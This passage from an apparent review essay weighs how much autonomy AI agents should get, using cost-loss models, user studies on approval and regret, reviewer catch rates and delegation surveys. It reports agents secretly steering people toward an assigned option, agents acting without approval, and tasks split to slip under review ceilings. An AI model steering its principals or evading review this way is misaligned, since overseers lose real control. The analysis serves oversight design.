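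The model measures everything on one scale of utility. It can therefore justify a high ceiling for a misaligned agent on some classes of task, but it does not separately represent decisions that a person must make. A principal who used it to set ceilings would still need the non-delegability limit.

### Failures that come together and losses that add up

The rule of three requires independent runs, but software often fails in batches. Suppose an agent releases 7,200 payments without a mistake, in 72 batches of 100, and each batch depends on a single supplier file, so that a wrong file makes the whole batch fail. The record therefore contains only 72 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.2 per cent instead of 0.042 per cent. The regret is also larger, since one bad file affects 100 payments.

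Average quality can hide this kind of risk. In one of Azevedo's simulations, two branches of a workflow depended on the same earlier step. The dependence changed average quality by less than 1 per cent, but when the shared step failed, quality where the branches met dropped by 29 per cent. Review has the same problem if the reviewer relies on the same faulty file as the agent, because d will be lowest for the errors that matter.

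The threshold still gives the right answer for many small actions when their losses simply add up, because the costs of review add up too. With the same prices, an $8 purchase never justifies a $5 review, even if the agent is always wrong. If the agent makes 10,000 such purchases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, the company loses $4,000, while reviewing them all would have cost $50,000.

It fails when each error makes later ones worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with an average cost per action of

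c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. If errors spread, a mixture can be best. In the book's examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the cost of review should take 78 per cent of its actions alone. When the harm reaches 80 per cent of the cost of review, the share falls to 8 per cent, although each review still costs more than the harm from a single isolated error. The model is conceptual, and its numbers depend on a value of β that nobody has measured.

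A company can limit accumulation by setting a budget. Zhang and Zhang's grants can include a maximum number of protected actions, after which the agent has to stop. A limit on total spending would suit purchases better, because a small order and a large one each count as one action. The company could also review each day's purchases together, which takes far less work than checking each one.

### Losses without a bound and tasks in pieces

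As L grows, the permitted failure rate approaches zero and the number of runs needed grows without limit. An agent that pays a $20,000 invoice may have access to an account holding $2 million. If an error could empty the account, L is $2 million, and showing that the agent may act alone would take about 720,000 flawless runs. Restricting the agent to one payment of $20,000 brings the requirement back to 7,200. Containment of the kind Zhang and Zhang describe is therefore often an easier way to justify autonomy than more testing.

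If nobody can bound the loss, review does not solve the problem, because nobody can bound the loss from the failures that reviewers miss either. Review would still have a lower expected cost under the formula than letting the agent act alone, but neither may be acceptable. The company has to find a way to cap the loss or keep the task from the agent. Inventing a large number for L and treating the result as a measurement would be a mistake.

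Someone can also get around a ceiling by dividing a task. Suppose an agent replaces a $20,000 payment with 100 payments of $200. Each has the same regret as the client email, and the permitted failure rate rises from 0.042 to 4.2 per cent. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, letting all 100 go through unchecked costs $800 on average, while reviewing them separately costs $820, including the failures that reviewers miss, so review no longer seems worthwhile. But if a clerk could check the whole set once for $5 and catch the same share of failures, the total would be $325. Splitting the payment multiplied the cost of review without making anything safer. Banks face a similar problem with customers who divide deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

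The remedy is to classify the combined result. *Toward a Science of Intent* requires a sequence of actions to satisfy rules for the whole sequence, even if the agent may take each step separately. An organisation might let the same person draft some payments and approve others, but forbid them to do both for the same payment. But dividing a task into parts that someone can check and stop separately, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, can reduce the risk, and the parts may then deserve a lower class.

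The non-delegability limit needs similar protection. An agent could score an employee's attendance, compare it with colleagues' scores, recommend dismissal and write the letter, and each step could fall in a class that permits it. If the manager then only signs the letter, the agent has in effect made the decision. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole dismissal, whatever ceilings apply to the individual steps.

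## What user studies show about approval and regret

The cost-loss threshold includes a loss only when an agent makes a mistake. Users also object to some actions that turn out well, which is a second reason to make an agent ask first. But experiments on reviewers cast doubt on how many mistakes an approval step prevents.

### An email sent without a preview

*Assistant or Actor?* describes an experiment with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. Each student spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They used it for five everyday tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, working with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much the students wanted the agent to ask before acting.

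| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule, and their wish for approval was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. The agent had sent the message without showing anyone the text. All 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview.

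The assignment check had the highest stakes of any task in the study, because a student who handed in the wrong file could lose marks. Yet students were about as relaxed about it as about the schedule. The researchers infer that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

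The comparison is also a poor test of stakes because nobody saw the agent take a high-stakes action. In the assignment check, the agent only named the file it took to be the final version, and the student still had to submit it. The result fits better with Hsu and colleagues' proposal to grade actions instead of whole tasks, which puts reading a file and writing to an outsider in very different classes.

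All the students did the tasks in the same order, so some of their reaction to the email task may be due to it coming early in the session. They also used only one agent, in a version that sends emails without a preview. If it had shown them a draft, the email task might have scored much like the others.

### Regret without a failure

Most of the students thought the email itself was adequate or good, but felt delegation regret because it was sent before they saw it. Eight students felt a milder form of this regret in the schedule task, when they were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file.

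The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have come from the message itself. The students may also have rated the task lower because of the way the agent sent it.

Whether the agent acted without authorisation is also debatable, because the task was to draft and send an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should review it first, since they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. The students had authorised an email but not that particular text, which a preview would have let them approve.

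Delegation regret therefore adds a cost that does not depend on failure. Suppose a user would pay g dollars to avoid having an email sent unseen. If the agent acts alone, the average cost rises from pL to pL + g, and acting alone is worthwhile only when

p ≤ (c − g)/(dL)

At the earlier prices for the client email, a g of $2 lowers the highest acceptable failure rate from 4.2 to 2.5 per cent. If g is more than the $5 cost of a review, even an agent that never fails should ask first. These prices are invented, and the study did not put a price on the discomfort.

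A high g resembles non-delegability in that the agent must ask for approval however often it has succeeded. But this requirement comes from the user's own preference, so the user can give it up. Someone who has read a hundred good drafts may become willing to let the agent send the next one without asking. An employee's claim to a human decision about their dismissal would remain even if their manager became willing to delegate it. Whether delegation regret fades with experience is unknown and cannot be determined from a single 45-minute session.

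### Deletions that people were willing to hand over

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied what people delegate when they have a choice. They built a web application for managing posts, users and roles, and 73 undergraduates worked through the same 16 tasks in it. Of these, 23 had only the ordinary pages and buttons, 25 also had a chat assistant that could carry out the tasks, and 25 had the assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

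Each task involved reading, creating, updating or deleting a record. Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for updates and deletions, which can destroy data. Participants averaged 0.39 chat turns per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). About half of the variation in use came from differences between people. Some used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly at all, even among those told to use it.

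Students wanted to approve an email in one study and let an assistant delete records in another, but the two results are compatible. *Delegating or Doing?* measures whether people used an assistant, and *Assistant or Actor?* measures how much they wanted an agent to check with them. Someone may tell an assistant to delete a post and still want to see "Delete this post?" before it does. The consequences also differed, since the email goes to a professor who will judge the student by it, while the deleted posts belonged to an application built for the experiment.

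Dizon and colleagues consider their result on risk inconclusive because the number of chat turns doesn't show whether people used the assistant carefully. Half of the people who had an assistant were told to use it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would choose on their own.

The two studies' findings are more consistent on differences between people. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students disagreed widely about whether an agent should ask for approval before tasks such as searching a folder or planning a schedule (the standard deviation was between 1.3 and 1.5 points for four of the tasks), but mostly agreed about the email (0.8 points). Part of this difference arises because ratings close to the top of a scale have less room to vary. A company could reasonably set one ceiling for everything that reaches outsiders and let each user choose the active level for the rest.

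Users should not be expected to protect themselves by delegating less. Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews, confirmation steps and undo options into everything the agent does, and making them at least as strong as those in the ordinary interface.

### Asking only about risky messages

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people feel most in control when an agent asks them about everything, which in principle gives them the most control. The 450 participants, all in the United States, supplied real personal information, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each of them in a simulated group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip.

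The experiment compared three levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the participant had to approve or edit every message. With full autonomy, the participant could only watch. With "risk-contingent" autonomy, the agent sent most messages itself, but a second AI model checked each one and held back for approval any that seemed to reveal something sensitive. Risk-contingent autonomy is close to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The experiment also varied how much information the agent had, from everything the participant had supplied to none.

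People who used the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy and more trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, even though they approved fewer messages. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from no autonomy on any of the main outcomes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval requests tire people and put the responsibility on them without helping them exercise it. At least in terms of how users feel, this supports requiring approval only for certain classes of action.

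The evidence that selective approval helps people notice leaks is much weaker. With the risk-contingent agent, 68 per cent of participants recognised that the agent had revealed private information, compared with 62 per cent with no autonomy and 58 per cent with full autonomy. These percentages appear to cover only the participants whose agent knew everything, 50 at each level. If so, the counts are 34, 31 and 29 people, and chance could easily produce such differences.

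Overall, more than a third of these participants did not notice when a message disclosed something they had marked as private earlier in the session, so a button to block the message would not have helped them.

Selective approval also depends on the detector. When the researchers checked all 2,250 messages by hand, they found that it raised only three false alarms but missed 61 disclosures, about 16 per cent of all disclosures. With the risk-contingent agent, a missed message goes out without anyone's approval. A class ceiling that requires approval for every message to an outsider avoids this problem but interrupts people more often. The chat was a simulation, and people might pay closer attention if their secrets could reach a real colleague.

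### Decisions that depend on personal values

Some decisions depend on values that people have never put into words, rather than on a rule the user has already stated, such as keeping a secret. In advance care planning, people record which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI agent could speak for someone at that point. They held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over, most of whom had experienced a life-limiting illness, either their own or that of someone close to them.

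Each participant first told a prototype agent what mattered to them, including how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and chose whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7 per cent), but in nine of those it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. Its recommendation matched the participant's own choice in only 56 cases (75 per cent). By a count of the published decisions, a fixed rule of recommending CPR in the first two scenarios and not in the last three would have matched 53. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but a gap of three cases is little evidence that the agent had learned any one person's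 values.

The agent and the participant initially disagreed in 19 cases, and in nearly half of them the participant later adopted the agent's view. They may have had good reason to, since hearing arguments is part of making a hard decision well, but a person's agreement afterwards is poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand. Nine of the 15 participants also changed their stated preferences during the session, so an agent relying on instructions from years earlier might represent wishes the person no longer holds.

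Valente would keep irreversible medical decisions with the person concerned, but a patient who has lost the capacity to decide must rely on someone else, realistically a relative or a doctor. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misrepresented patients' wishes about a third of the time. In their own study, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. Regret depends on the available alternatives, so delegating to an imperfect agent may carry little regret for a patient who has nobody, but a study of 15 volunteers making hypothetical choices cannot establish this.

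Sim and colleagues grouped the participants' ideas into four roles for such an agent: helping people work out their values, teaching them through imagined cases, defending their recorded wishes in a dispute, and acting as a proxy with a human signing off on each decision. Sign-off keeps a person responsible for the decision only if that person would sometimes refuse.

### People who choose what the agent prefers

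*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, 2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, concerns experts' judgement calls in research. In a trial it reports, researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The similarity to the 86.7 per cent in the care planning study is a coincidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the trial.

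How worrying the figure is depends on what people would have chosen without the agent. If the two options were equally attractive, people would pick the one the agent favoured about half the time by chance, so 86 per cent would be a very large effect. If most experts already preferred that option, the effect would be smaller. Pistillo and colleagues quote the percentage without a comparison rate or the number of participants. It shows that an agent can usually get people to end up with the option it favours, but not how often it changed their minds.

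Checking for errors would not reveal this kind of influence, because both options may be defensible. If an assistant favored dismissing an employee over giving a warning, it could present accurate attendance records and still lead the manager to choose dismissal. Pistillo and colleagues link the result to a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on formal and real authority. People whose only role is to approve options someone else has prepared tend to accept them.

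Narrowed attention is one possible mechanism. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs concentrated on the path the agent had taken and lost track of the rest of the page. Two participants inspected only the tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. Another said they had not even seen the products the agent didn't pick. These observations come from a few people and do not show how common the problem is.

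One remedy is to have people commit to a choice before they see the agent's recommendation, as Sim and colleagues did. Their 19 cases of initial disagreement were visible only because participants had already answered. With an "approve" button alone, at least nine of those cases might have looked like ordinary agreement. Asking for a choice first takes more time, so it suits dismissals better than routine emails. It also gives a practical reason for placing dismissal at level 1, though none of these studies compared it with asking only for approval.

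### How many errors reviewers catch

The value of an approval step as a safeguard against mistakes depends mainly on the share of failures that reviewers catch, which the cost-loss model calls d. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants worked on programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks.

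Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. Many were highly confident in code that was wrong. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

The 60 per cent catch rate assumed for the supplier payment may therefore be too high for errors that come with no warning sign. Suppose a $20,000 payment fails once in a thousand times, and a $5 review catches only 30 per cent of failures. The average cost per payment would be $19 with review ($5 for the review and $14 for the failures it misses) and $20 without, so the review would save only $1.

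Habit may lower d further. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the system had been doing well. One recalled starting to check again after finding a citation to an article that did not exist. If people generally behave this way, an agent's good record makes its reviewers less likely to catch its rare failures.

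Experienced people take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes developers who trust that an agent will do what its plan says and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, which Dissanayake and colleagues call a silent defect.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps mixed with summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers built a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Greater confidence without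 greater accuracy could do harm if it leads a company to raise a ceiling on agents' autonomy.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three real scientific experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors that components called "cogs" had introduced. These percentages don't measure how many errors someone reviewing alone would catch, because another member of the team could find an error first.

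The person still helped by noticing that the measurements lay on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. This led one of the agents to correct the underlying code. The agents often found faults in code and logs, while the person could judge whether the results made physical sense.

For some work, a catch rate is hard to define. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses contained major methodological errors, without knowing that AI agents had produced the analyses. Three reviewers judged each one, and their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If experts can't agree on what counts as a major error, one expert's approval depends heavily on who is reviewing.

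Catch rates are also low when people review human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials of peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training packages helped only modestly. A human reviewer who misses most serious errors may therefore be performing normally, and replacing them with another person is unlikely to help much.

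Approval should work best when the reviewer can see the mistake in what the agent shows and knows what the right answer looks like. An email preview often meets both conditions, since the user knows whom they meant to write to and what they wanted to say. When an invoice contains a fraudster's bank details, the reviewer can't see the mistake and doesn't know the correct details.

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Weber and Taneja recommend. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often they notice. They suggest similar tests for people who check AI agents' work, and for people who hold decisions that a company has chosen not to delegate. For the second group, the company would measure how often they override a deliberately flawed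 proposal. Reviewers may concentrate harder when they suspect a test, so the results would probably be better than everyday performance. But the tests would still give the company a value of d for its own emails or payments, which an experiment on programmers cannot provide.

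## What surveys and task ratings show about where people draw the line

The experiments on approval each covered only a few tasks. Surveys can cover far more because respondents only have to imagine delegating a task, though they may want something different once an agent is working for them. Surveys can also show whether people consider the stakes when deciding how much to delegate, which is an assumption behind risk classes based on regret.

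### A hundred tasks in 2019

An early survey of this kind, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), predates agents built on large language models. It covered 100 tasks chosen from research papers, news coverage, job descriptions and everyday life. The respondents were US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and each saw one task. Half imagined doing the task themselves (the personal version), and half imagined asking a qualified person to do it (the expert version). The survey collected 992 usable responses, about five per task in each version.

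Respondents rated statements about four factors:

- *Motivation* is how much they would enjoy, value or want to master the task (personal version only).
- *Difficulty* covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes.
- *Risk* covers the chance of failure, its impact, and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- *Trust* covers the AI's ability, whether it would protect the respondent's interests, and whether it would need to explain itself.

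They then chose who should do the work: (1) a person alone, (2) a person with AI assisting, (3) AI with a person assisting, or (4) AI alone. A person with AI assisting was the most popular choice in both versions, and few people chose AI alone. The table gives the average answers for some of the tasks.

| Task | Version | Trust in the AI's ability (1 to 5) | Preferred arrangement (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
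| Schedule an important business meeting | Personal | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Diagnose flu | Expert | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Decide whom to hire | Expert | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Decide whom to hire | Personal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Read bedtime stories to one's child | Personal | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Explain a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options | Expert | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Serve on a jury | Personal | 1.2 | 1.4 |

No task averaged 3.5 or more, the cut-off for an overall preference for full automation. Averaging partly explains this. With five answers, a task can reach 3.5 only if at least three people choose full automation, and even three are not enough if the other two want a person to lead.

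Lubars and Tan found that trust in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 in the personal version of their survey and 0.59 in the expert version. Trust that the AI would protect the respondent's interests came next. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skill or creativity. The link with risk was surprisingly weak. In the expert version, the impact of a failure had a correlation of −0.11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, and no part of the risk factor remained significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

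People may prefer to do a task themselves even when little is at stake. Respondents thought the bedtime story was less risky than scheduling the meeting but were much less willing to delegate it, apparently because they would enjoy reading to their child. Classifying tasks by regret would put the story among the safest to hand over.

### Doing the work, leading it and having the last word

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health, and each respondent judged one scenario from every area. Their main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People wanted it to do the entire task in 15 per cent of responses and none of it in 16 per cent.

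Respondents were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32 per cent of answers were "none". They were divided on personal finance, wanting the AI to do everything in 17 per cent of answers and nothing in 19 per cent.

For communication, a quarter of the answers were "the entire amount". The main question measures only how much work people would hand over, so this result is consistent with *Assistant or Actor?*, where students wanted to approve emails.

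Wheeler and colleagues therefore distinguish four parts of delegation. *Execution* is how much of the task the AI performs, *collaboration* is how far the person stays involved, *leadership* is how far the AI directs the work, and *authority* is who approves or overrides consequential actions. A traveller who chooses a flight and tells an agent to book it has delegated the execution but none of the leadership. If the traveller instead lets the agent plan a whole holiday but wants to approve it before paying, they have delegated both but kept the final authority.

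A single scale of autonomy can misrepresent how much influence an agent has. The first traveller's agent works alone, as at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, but makes no important choices. The second arrangement is clearly level 4, yet it gives the agent far more influence over the trip. An organisation can still use the scale as a summary, but its ceilings should also specify who sets the plan and who has final authority. Final authority matters most for non-delegability, while a regret limit may require a person at whichever point mistakes are easiest to catch.

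The statistics support this separation less firmly than the examples do. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the task, so those two parts tend to go together. The rating for collaboration had no independent association with automation, which they take as evidence that collaboration and automation are not opposites. But the survey asked how much collaboration would be *needed* for success, and people who expect to have to help an error-prone agent do not necessarily want to.

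No rating question covered final authority, so the evidence comes from 2,156 usable written answers about how the AI should do the task. Respondents asked for help or guidance in 66 per cent of these answers and for the AI to carry out the task in 48 per cent, with both in about a quarter. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. One person, for example, wanted an agent to arrange appointments but get approval before confirming any. Respondents were not asked directly about approval, so many may have wanted it without thinking to mention it. Even so, the figure gives little support to the claim that most people want AI to do the work while they keep the final say.

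### Why developers keep some work for themselves

Lubars and Tan's bedtime story suggests that people hold on to tasks they care about doing. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on paid work in a larger study, *You Shall Not Pass!*. They asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They then used three language models to rate the written answers of 448 developers on a five-level scale for the most autonomy each person would accept for a task.

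The five levels differ from Feng and colleagues'. At the first, AI has no role, and at the second, it makes suggestions. At the third, it produces the work, but the developer must approve it before it takes effect, much as at Feng and colleagues' level 4. At the fourth, its work takes effect unless the developer vetoes it, and at the fifth, it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The median answer was the third level. In 26 per cent of responses, developers would let AI proceed without requiring approval.

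The developers also rated each task on four measures: its importance to the project and their own goals ("value"), how far they identified with it and enjoyed it ("identity"), how responsible they felt for the outcome ("accountability") and how much mental effort it took ("demand"). The table shows how the odds of accepting more AI autonomy changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in each rating. A figure below 1 means developers were less willing to give AI autonomy as the rating rose, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The first column is calculated from the study's coefficients, which are based on 1,476 task responses.

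| Rating | Any higher level | Letting AI produce the work | Letting AI proceed without sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Identity | 0.88* | 0.89 | 0.78* |
| Accountability | 0.93 | 0.82* | 0.91 |
| Demand | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.20* |

Identity was the only rating that predicted the overall level of autonomy developers would accept (β = −0.13, p = 0.017). The effect was small: a rating one standard deviation higher went with about 12 per cent lower odds of accepting more autonomy. Accountability and demand predicted developers' answers only at particular steps. Developers who felt responsible for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, and those facing demanding tasks were more willing to give up the final sign-off.

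The type of work made a much larger difference. Developers' odds of accepting more autonomy were 0.42 times as high for design and planning as for writing and fixing code, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. For testing, code review and security, the odds were 1.67 times as high as for writing and fixing code.

None of the four ratings measures regret, because none covers how much worse a failure would be than the best alternative or whether anyone could undo it. Value comes closest, but both mistakes and delays do more harm on an important task. The analysis also compares tasks within each type of work, so if design is riskier than coding as a whole, most of that difference will appear in the figure for design rather than the figure for value. One developer did give a regret-based reason for limiting AI's role in design, writing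 that a misunderstanding at that stage could derail a whole project.

The same problem affects the everyday survey. Wheeler and colleagues found that neither a task's effect on a respondent's own long-term well-being or identity nor its effect on people they cared about independently predicted how much they would delegate. But the model adjusted for the area of life and for trust in the agent. If people trust agents less when the stakes are high, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect of the stakes. The surveys therefore show that people's preferences are a poor measure of regret, not that people ignore it.

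Classes based on regret could conflict with developers' preferences. A small internal script that someone enjoys writing might have a ceiling of level 5, because its failure would do almost no harm. The developer can easily resolve this conflict by keeping the active level lower, but a manager who treated the ceiling as a target would take away work the developer values.

The opposite conflict is more serious. Developers may be happy to hand over a tedious security scan even if a missed flaw could be very expensive. The result for demand also suggests that people give up sign-off when they are struggling to keep up, but being overworked doesn't reduce the harm from a failure. In these cases the regret limit should override the preference.

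Choudhuri and colleagues also found large differences between individual developers. The ratings, the type of work and the developers' experience and attitudes together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49 per cent. Developers with more experience of AI and a greater tolerance for risk accepted more. All the developers worked for one company that strongly supports AI, so average acceptance may be lower elsewhere.

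### Tasks rated by language models

The surveys cover too few tasks to classify all the work in an economy. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The ratings measure what publicly available agents without robots could do, not what people want them to do.

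| Level | What the agent can do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | Nothing that performs or speeds up a substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| L1, augmentation | Assist a person step by step | 24.1% |
| L2, partial delegation | Complete substantial parts, while a person does an essential step or checks the work | 47.6% |
| L3, full delegation | Complete the task to a competent worker's standard, given only the goal and access | 2.4% |

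When the models disagreed, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower rating, then weighted each task by its importance and frequency. On that measure, 81.8 per cent of managers' work was at least partly delegable, the highest share of any major occupational group, but very little was wholly delegable. Clerical workers had a similar share at L2 or above, 78.3 per cent, and by far the largest share at L3.

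This pattern resembles the office assistant's role in a dismissal, but an L2 rating does not show that a manager should decide. The models also recorded four barriers to full delegation. For managers, they flagged lack of access to systems, data or places on 74 per cent of the work, though a company could remove many of these barriers by giving an agent a password. They flagged dependence on personal trust or persuasion on 52 per cent, and accountability, meaning that law, a licence or liability requires a person to do or sign the task, on only 36 per cent.

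The levels also combine what agents can do with what they are allowed to do. The models were instructed to ignore what the law allows, yet Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño explain that a radiology report stays at L1 or L2 because a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign it. An L2 task may therefore be one that agents still get wrong, or one they do well but are not allowed to complete alone. Better software could raise the ceiling only in the first case, so anyone using the ratings to set ceilings would need to check the barriers as well as the level.

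The result depends partly on the prompt. The researchers repeated the ratings of 1,500 tasks with a standard prompt that describes the model as a coding agent with tools. The share of tasks that Sonnet rated L2 or above rose from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent, though the tasks and definitions were the same.

### Would two raters choose the same class?

A class is useful only if different people would put the same task in it. Several of these studies report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed between raters, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

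α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The figures are not interchangeable, because the raters were judging different things.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan, personal version | Members of the public with each other | The arrangement they would prefer | 0.063 |
| Lubars and Tan, expert version | Members of the public with each other | The arrangement they would prefer | 0.174 |
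| Choudhuri and colleagues | Two researchers and a panel of three models | Which level a developer's written answer described | 0.93 |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Two language models from one company | What an agent could do | 0.75 |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | A group of people with the models' combined rating | What an agent could do | 0.88 |

The 0.93 means that coders interpreted the developers' answers similarly, not that the developers agreed with each other. Lubars and Tan provide the most direct evidence on whether ordinary people draw the same line, and their respondents mostly did not. In the personal version of the survey, people given the same task disagreed about 94 per cent as much as they would have by chance. Cleaning one's house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks.

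That disagreement may be reasonable, since some people enjoy cleaning and a question about preference has no correct answer. Raters who apply written criteria for reversibility or financial loss are answering the same question, so they should agree more. Lubars and Tan did not train their raters and think training might improve agreement.

The language-model ratings suggest that shared definitions help raters agree, but even with an alpha of 0.75, the two models gave different levels to 32.5 per cent of the tasks. The share of the world's working time spent on tasks that are at least partly delegable is 35.3 per cent by Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4 per cent by Haiku's. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may also share mistakes that alpha does not measure.

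The comparison with people has a different weakness. A group led by Jiménez Londoño, helped by student raters, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group didn't record who rated which task, so nobody can calculate how much the raters agreed with each other.

Despite the high alpha of 0.88, the human raters and the models disagreed in a way that matters for ceilings. The human raters judged 50 tasks fully delegable, but the models' combined rating put 42 of them at L2. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say the difference was almost entirely about whether a person still needed to check work the agent could complete, which is the choice between level 4 and level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Alpha is still high because it treats a one-level difference as minor and because the raters agreed about many tasks far from this boundary.

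Groups with different knowledge may also draw the line in different places. Wheeler and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' 2025 study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

None of these studies had independent teams classify the same tasks by regret and non-delegability, so we don't know whether they would choose the same classes. A good test would report agreement separately at each boundary between classes, especially the one beyond which the agent can act without a person's approval. It would also ask the teams to record their reasons, since two teams could choose the same class for a task and still disagree about whether a good track record could ever justify more autonomy.

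### Acceptable defaults and justified limits

Preference data can help a company choose an agent's default level of autonomy, up to a ceiling. A coding agent might prepare changes for a developer to approve, but only make suggestions about design. A travel-booking agent could arrange a trip and stop before paying. Because individuals differ so much, each user should be able to raise or lower these defaults, up to the ceiling. The surveys are suitable evidence for choosing defaults because a default that most users immediately change is a bad one.

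These findings are much weaker evidence about where responsibility ought to lie. Factors that made people more willing to delegate included trust in the agent, experience with AI, tolerance for risk and the prospect of saving money, but none of these affects whether a dismissed employee is owed a human decision.

The surveys also mostly asked the wrong people for this purpose. Lubars and Tan asked respondents to imagine making a hiring decision or asking someone else to make it, but not being the applicant. A manager's willingness to delegate shows what the manager would find convenient or safe. Even a survey of applicants would not settle the question, since a majority might accept automated rejections that wrong a minority.

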